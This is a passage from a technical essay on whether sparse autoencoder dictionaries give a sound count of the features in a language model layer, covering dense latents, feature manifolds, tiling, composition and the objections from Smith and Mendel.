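- Some, in the last layer studied, promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.

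Other latents seemed to stand for different things in different texts. One pair in layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one passage, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues strengthened either latent in such pairs, the model's continuation often moved towards the topic that latent had followed in the passage. If these directions work like temporary labels, one latent can stand for many concepts, and counting latents would undercount the concepts.

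Dense latents can also make the count too high. Many come in nearly opposite pairs, like some of those in OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. This is probably because a latent cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to cover both directions along one line.

Dense features are evidence against the idea that everything in a layer is in superposition. A feature present on a third of tokens constantly occurs alongside others, so training should favor giving it a direction of its own, which leaves fewer dimensions for the sparse features to share. But a few hundred dense directions would still leave most of the dimensions available in a layer that has thousands. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

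Dense structure can also produce a large error without any missing directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers activations with one stable direction and random variation spread evenly over many others. Suppose there are 100 of these other directions, all at right angles, and the variation has the same total size as the stable part. Each would then typically be a tenth as strong as the stable direction. An SAE with all 101 directions in its dictionary that can use only ten per input would keep the stable one and the nine strongest of the rest, losing about 60 percent of the variation. The error would be large even though the layer has no superposition, since it has 101 features in at least 101 dimensions.

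### Too few active latents

The limit on active latents can cause nonlinear error even when the features are sparse. Suppose two features at right angles occur together with varying strengths, and an SAE has a latent for each but may use only one per input. It keeps the stronger feature and drops the weaker, so the length of the error is the smaller of the two strengths, which no linear function can compute. Adding latents doesn't help unless they represent combinations of the two features.

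This could explain much of what Engels and colleagues observed, because the nonlinear error stayed constant when they held L0 fixed and fell when L0 was higher. But raising L0 would also reduce the error from dense structure, so the pattern is consistent with both explanations.

Setting the limit too low also damages the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes an artificial example in which 11 features are present on average and tend to occur together. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed related features in every latent, while one with an L0 of 18 mixed some features but still had many correct latents. A dictionary with wrong directions leaves an error that a better encoder cannot remove, which would fit the disappointing result with gradient pursuit.

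Raising L0 indefinitely doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activations began to learn many dense latents when 256 or 512 could be active. At 512, a larger dictionary improved the reconstruction much less than it did with fewer active latents, and the latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret. With that many active latents, an SAE can come close to using the directions in which the activations vary most, without having learned the features.

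An L0 that is too low is compatible with any total number of features above it, so this explanation neither supports nor refutes superposition. But it would lower the maximum possible M, because a layer can represent fewer features in total when several hundred are active at once instead of 60.

### Codes that are not sums

The explanation most damaging to the counts is that part of the activation vector isn't a sum of feature directions at all. Engels and colleagues allow for this by adding a term to the linear representation hypothesis:

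$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M + \text{Dense}(x)$$

The extra term could be noise, or it could be information in a form that no small set of directions captures. Research on recurrent neural networks, an older kind of network that processes sequences step by step, found "onion-like" features of this kind. It is unclear whether large language models use such features. The nonlinear error does not measure them, since "nonlinear" here means only that a linear formula failed to predict the error from the activation.

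Experiments on GPT-2 give some reason to think a list of latents is an incomplete description. Small changes to a real activation have little effect on the model's output until they pass a certain size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations made by adding up SAE latents lack this stable region. Choosing the latents to match the statistics and geometry of real ones made the artificial activations more realistic, but they still lacked the stable region.

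Real features depend on one another, so an arbitrary collection of latents can be unrealistic even if every real activation is a sum of features. Such unrealistic collections therefore don't necessarily imply a nonlinear code. But if nonlinear codes do make up much of the error, an SAE could approximate them with more and more latents, each covering a narrow range of inputs. The error would keep falling as the dictionary grew, even though the new latents wouldn't correspond to additional features.

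## Features with several dimensions, and concepts built from combinations

Latents that each cover a narrow range of inputs may all be pieces of one feature. The standard example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B on which the days lie in order, with Sunday next to Monday. A feature like this, whose values form a continuous shape in several dimensions, is called a feature manifold.

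Researchers have since found others. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarises work on whole numbers, which lie on a kind of helix in three mid-sized language models. The helix repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and the models use it to add and subtract. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line along a curve, which helps it predict where the line will break. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of one value to the centre of the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly.

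### How an SAE covers a circle

Suppose the weekday feature is a circle of radius one in a plane. An SAE can reproduce every point on it with four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. A point at 45 degrees takes two of these latents at strength 0.71 each, so the sparsity penalty is 1.41. An extra latent pointing at 45 degrees reproduces the same point on its own, with a penalty of 1. If the latents are evenly spaced and the reconstruction is exact, the average penalty around the circle is 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24.

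Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from such a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until there were dozens, each firing on its own arc, a pattern they call tiling. Counting latents would therefore turn one two-dimensional feature into dozens of features.

Checking whether latents recur in a second dictionary does not solve the problem. If two dictionaries each place 24 latents evenly around the same circle, every latent in one is within 7.5 degrees of a latent in the other, a cosine of at least 0.99, so all 24 count as matches. Paulo and Belrose's two Llama 3 8B dictionaries had about 39,000 latents in common. If all of these lay on such circles, 24 to a circle, they would need only about 3,250 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, and there would be no superposition.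 Nobody has suggested that the tiling is this extensive, but the matches alone do not rule it out.

### Tiles or new features

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so those that tile a common feature are not available for rare ones. Michaud and colleagues worked out how training should divide them. They assume that each latent belongs to a single feature and that different features lie in subspaces at right angles. This excludes superposition and absorption, but it makes the total loss a simple sum. If feature i has prevalence p_i and gets n_i latents, which leave a loss of L(n_i) whenever it is present, training has to minimise

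$$\sum_i p_i\,L(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i n_i = N$$

When every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and the best dictionary of N latents covers the N most common features. To model manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on each feature falls gradually, as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents assigned to that feature. A small β means extra latents reduce the loss slowly but keep reducing it for a long time. The prevalence of the ith most common feature is again proportional to i^(−(1 + α)).

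Giving feature i one more latent reduces the total loss by about p_i β n_i^(−(1 + β)). In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Setting the gains equal gives

$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

where κ grows with the dictionary. The rarest feature the SAE finds has rank D and gets about one latent, so κ is about D^γ. Adding up all the latents gives

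$$N \approx D^{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. N then grows as D^γ, so the number of features found, D, grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If α is smaller than β, the sum keeps growing as D^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and D grows in proportion to N.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.5, or 0.7. A dictionary with 100 times as many latents would find only about 25 times as many features. Most of the additional latents would represent features that the smaller dictionary had already found.

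A single manifold can have a similar effect. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and gave every other feature a single direction. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A β of 0.05 would account for this figure. About 97 percent of the latents would then tile the manifold, and adding one more there would reduce the loss by about as much as a first latent for the feature ranked 2.9 millionth.

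Even if the number of features captured grows in proportion to the number of latents, the number of latents is not a good count of features. The formulas imply that the share of latents that capture a new feature approaches (β − α)/(1 + β). With β = 0.05 and α = 0, as under Zipf's law, this limit is one in 21. The share would probably be higher, because a feature's first latent is likely to reduce the loss much more than later ones.

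### Whether real dictionaries do this

Michaud and colleagues did not know α or β for real models. Their estimate of α from the Gemma Scope frequency slopes had the wrong sign. They also considered estimating α from the exponents that describe how language models improve with size, which are 0.07 in one study and 0.34 in another, but they call this approach highly speculative. If α is 0.34 and β is 0.05, a dictionary 100 times larger finds about 37 times as many features. If α is 0.07, the number of features found grows almost in proportion to the number of latents in the long run.

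Error curves from real dictionaries give some information about both exponents. In this model, the total loss falls as N^−α or N^−β, whichever is slower. With 32 active latents, the shrinking part of GPT-4's error had an exponent of 0.163, which would mean that α and β are both at least 0.163. But a part of the error that fell with an exponent of only 0.05 could have been mistaken for part of the constant in the fitted formula.

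Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial features shaped like hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. The loss on the higher-dimensional spheres was still falling at 10,000 latents, but the simulation extends such a trend to nearly 100 million latents.

A real feature's contribution to the activation vector can vary in length as well as direction, because the feature can be present more or less strongly. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents once they had about twice as many latents as the feature had dimensions. The SAEs had probably learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along an axis. A circle would then take about four latents, and an eight-dimensional feature about 16. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds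 do not cause the problem in practice.

The thresholds in these SAEs may explain the difference. A latent needs a high threshold to fire on only a short arc of a circle, and a point in the same direction at half the length can fall below that threshold. This explanation would not apply to TopK SAEs, which choose latents by rank, because changing a vector's length does not change the order of the latents on one circle. The experiments covered ReLU SAEs and a variant with a learned threshold, but not TopK SAEs.

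Dictionaries trained on real activations should also contain many latents that point in nearly the same direction if they tile manifolds finely. On a circle with 24 evenly spaced latents, each has a neighbour at a cosine of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues looked for such neighbours in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and did not find a large share of latents with them, though some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97. In one dictionary of about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of every such latent was dead. Many of the live ones fired on single digits or letters, and the researchers wondered whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold before some of those latents died.

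This makes fine tiling of circles unlikely, but the check is weaker for features with more dimensions. If 10,000 latents pointed in random directions on a sphere in eight dimensions, a latent would typically have a cosine of only about 0.94 with its nearest neighbour, and evenly spaced latents would be further apart. Bhalla and colleagues also found that decoder cosines did not separate latents for colors, days and temperatures into their three groups, although they tested only three latents per group. The groups were easier to identify from which latents fired together.

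Bhalla and colleagues directly tested how many latents a manifold takes up in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE with eight or 16 latents per dimension of the model's activations, then added latents one at a time to reconstruct each manifold. The reconstruction kept improving well past the manifold's number of dimensions before levelling off. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a shorter account of the same work, calls this dilution, a middle case between using a small set of axes for the whole manifold and using a separate latent for every point. The levelling off suggests that manifolds inflate the count by a limited factor in these dictionaries, which have at most about 65,000 latents. The allocation model predicts a growing problem only as dictionaries get larger.

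Allowing more latents to be active at once helps with some of the errors in dictionaries that are too sparse, but it can make dilution worse. In artificial data with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs represented the manifolds most compactly with about four active latents. With more, several redundant latents were active for the same point.

### Concepts with no direction of their own

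A count can also be too high because a model builds some concepts out of others. For example, a model might represent each San Francisco café in Olah's estimate by combining features for a place, a trade and a name, without a separate feature for the café.

Suppose a layer has directions for 200 places, 50 kinds of business and 250 names. These 500 attributes can distinguish 2.5 million businesses (200 × 50 × 250). A layer with 4,096 dimensions could represent all 500 attributes without superposition, because it has room to give each one a direction at right angles to the others.

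A large enough dictionary might still learn millions of latents here, because using one latent for a frequent combination incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using three for its parts. The cafés that people write about most would get latents first, and a larger dictionary would have room for more cafés. This could also produce the pattern in the coverage study, where larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

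Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes this use of combinations, which he calls composition, from superposition. He illustrates the difference with colored shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, and neurons that are either on or off. In a compositional code, each color and each shape has its own neuron, so a green square turns on two neurons. In a code with maximal superposition, four neurons distinguish 16 colored shapes, each represented by a different on-off pattern.

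Both codes need fewer neurons than one per colored shape, but they draw on the same limited set of patterns. A group of m neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so at most m features fit. If only one item is ever present, the neurons can distinguish 2^m items. Real layers can mix the two strategies because only a small share of the possible combinations occurs. But composition uses up some of the capacity for superposition, because a layer can hold fewer features when more are active at once, and each café in the example activates three features instead of one.

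Composition has two disadvantages, and both give a model a reason to represent some combinations separately. The first arises when a single vector has to represent two cafés at once. The sum contains two places, two trades and two names, but doesn't show which name belongs to which place. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses ways a network could link each name to its place, including vectors that work as temporary labels. Such a label would look like a feature but wouldn't describe anything in the text, which would make features even harder to count.

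Composition also limits what a later neuron can detect. Olah gives the example of a neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. This is easy if every colored shape has its own neuron. If color and shape are separate, the neuron can only add a score for the color to a score for the shape. The scores for black circles and white triangles then have the same total as the scores for black triangles and white circles, so no threshold can separate the two pairs.

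The same difficulty can arise when a model stores facts about particular cafés. Suppose two chains each have one branch in each of two neighbourhoods. Each chain keeps only one branch open late, and the two late branches are in different neighbourhoods. Adding separate effects for chain and neighbourhood cannot give the right answer for all four branches. The model has to detect at least one specific combination of chain and neighbourhood in some layer, and that combination could then have its own direction in the next. So the cafés most likely to have directions are those for which Claude has stored a fact that does not follow from their attributes.

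### Evidence for a separate direction

Neither Claude's ability to answer questions about a café nor a successful linear probe for it establishes that the café has its own direction. Olah points out that in a layer with one neuron for each colored shape, a probe could detect "red" by adding up the neurons for red shapes, even though no single feature represents red. A probe can also find red squares when only "red" and "square" have their own directions. If each has strength 1 when present, the probe can check whether the two strengths add up to more than 1.5.

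A better test would compare average activations for combinations that share attributes. Let v stand for the average activation on texts about a given colored shape. If color and shape simply add up, then

$$v(\text{red square}) - v(\text{red circle}) - v(\text{blue square}) + v(\text{blue circle}) = 0$$

because each color and each shape appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A consistent remainder would mean that at least one of the four combinations has a component that its parts do not supply. The same calculation works for two chains of cafés in two neighbourhoods, provided that the texts do not differ in other ways, such as one branch being more famous.

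Researchers would then have to change the remainder and measure the effect. If it belongs to one café, removing it should impair Claude's recall of facts about that café but not about other businesses with the same name, trade or neighbourhood. They would need to repeat the test at several layers, since a café might be a sum of attributes in an early layer and have its own direction later. Finding an SAE latent for the café cannot replace these tests, because SAE training can favour such a latent whether the café has its own direction or is a sum of attributes. Leask and colleagues broke GPT-2 latents down into more general ones, which is consistent with composition but does not show how the model itself stores the parts.

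### Smith's objection to the strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts the reasoning behind the claim that orders of magnitude more features remain to be found. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024), he distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, which he considers well supported, is that some or many of a model's features have directions. The strong version is that all or nearly all of them do. Inferring a missing feature from a fact that a model can recall requires the strong version, because otherwise the model might recall the fact without having a direction for it.

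Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls knowledge of this kind tacit. A chess program needs to represent the board, but it does not need a feature for how knights move, because the procedures that choose its moves can follow the rule without representing it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, possibly without representing the reasons for that preference anywhere. If much of a language model's knowledge is tacit, the model could know far more things than it has features.

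Smith also questions whether every direction has a meaning that people could recognise. A program that repeats a step might keep a counter, which makes sense as part of the program but corresponds to nothing in the text. Researchers who look for latents with a clear description could overlook such variables, so their count of features could also be too low.

A commenter on Smith's essay argued that if a model combines several properties in one layer and also has to make a decision based on one of them, that property should have a direction, perpendicular to the boundary between the two outcomes. This is a reason to expect directions for properties that later layers act on separately, but not for everything the model represents. Another commenter pointed out that current methods can't distinguish a model that lacks directions for some features from one whose directions people can't interpret.

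Smith was also pessimistic because the strong version predicts that a large or well-tuned SAE should find one true set of features, and he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Later results are more encouraging, since most of the latents in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-latent dictionaries reappeared in larger ones. This is evidence that some directions are stable, which Smith accepts, but it does not show that they account for everything the model represents.

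### Mendel's objection from geometry

Jake Mendel raised a different problem in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). He argues that a copy of a layer with the same features firing on the same texts, but with their directions rearranged, would be less useful to the model. The days of the week, for example, lie in order around a circle, and maps of latent directions show related latents close together. The usual account of superposition doesn't explain these patterns, because it treats overlaps between features as a meaningless side effect of limited space.

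He illustrates what this could mean with an imaginary space in which the distance between two sentences is exactly how much their meanings differ. Sentences about blue boats would be close to sentences about other boats and other blue things. An SAE trained on this space would find clusters and seem to work well. But the clusters would come from the sentences people happen to write, and would not be the units from which the space is built. The number of clusters would depend on how finely the SAE divided the space.

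Mendel considers three possible outcomes. There might be many unrelated kinds of structure, each with its own explanation. A theory of how directions are arranged might supplement superposition, or a new theory might replace superposition and explain the success of SAEs as a side effect. He gives this last outcome a substantial probability. If a new theory does replace superposition, M might not be a basic quantity.

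The main reply is that superposition can allow for meaningful overlaps if the features are correlated. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites evidence that the statistics of the training text reflect which days are similar, and that these statistics shape the activations. But a later review of Mendel's post argues that a full set of correlations contains nearly all the interesting structure, so adding the correlations to the theory mostly restates what needs explaining.

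Newer work gives more reason to think the shapes are not accidents. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which the length of the shortest path along a manifold corresponds to how far apart two values of a concept are. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, distances along the activation manifolds for cyclic concepts approximately match distances between the model's output probabilities.

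It is less clear how much of a layer has this kind of structure. A comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* says that the search for circles involved thousands of plots and that most clusters did not look interesting. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the manifolds it shows were cherry-picked in about an hour. Researchers also tend to look for concepts whose shape they can guess, such as dates and numbers.

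### Whether continuous features can be counted

In Anthropic's July 2024 bulletin, Olah considered how to count the features in a manifold. Every point on the manifold defines a ray from the origin, along which the meaning stays fixed while its strength varies. Each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so a single circle has infinitely many features if every ray counts. Olah argued that no particular set of rays is privileged. An SAE could divide a circle representing the days of the week into seven latents, which might seem natural, or into 24.

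Counting the whole circle as one feature avoids this but requires a rule for what belongs together. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a single continuous feature. If the days were seven separate features that often occur together, the points between them would have no meaning.

Continuity does not always determine how many features to count. The helix for whole numbers could be one feature, or five if its four repeating parts and its steady increase count separately. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents for years often respond to the last digit, firing every ten years, while others respond to the decade. A year is then represented partly as a position on a curve and partly as a combination of digits. According to an account of the line-breaking study on Anthropic's Transformer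 Circuits Thread, Claude's character counts can be described both as continuous curves and as sets of discrete features that tile them.

Superposition does not depend on choosing between these descriptions, because it can be defined by dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues replace each feature direction in the linear representation hypothesis with a manifold that occupies k_i dimensions. Superposition then occurs when

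$$\sum_i k_i > d$$

For ordinary features every k_i is 1, so this is the usual condition that M exceeds d. With manifolds, features may have to overlap even when M is less than d. A layer of 4,096 dimensions with 3,000 single directions and 1,000 circles has only 4,000 features, but they need 5,000 dimensions. A layer of that size with only 1,000 circles needs 2,000 of its dimensions and has no superposition, even if an SAE tiles each circle with 24 latents, for a total of 24,000.

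To estimate this sum, researchers would need to group the latents that belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues tried to do this automatically by looking for latents that fire together more or less often than expected from their individual frequencies. They recovered the groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found an unexpected one that seems to track measurement error and uncertainty in scientific writing. But many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct, and the researchers regard the method as a workaround. Goodfire has since introduced SAE-like methods that give each concept a block of several directions from the start.

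Even for a single manifold, the number of dimensions it occupies depends on how small a component has to be before researchers ignore it. The curve for character counts has only one degree of freedom, since a count can only go up or down, but it bends through several dimensions of the residual stream. Olah suspects that bends like these can help a model tell nearby values apart, and warns against treating the smallest components of a manifold as noise.
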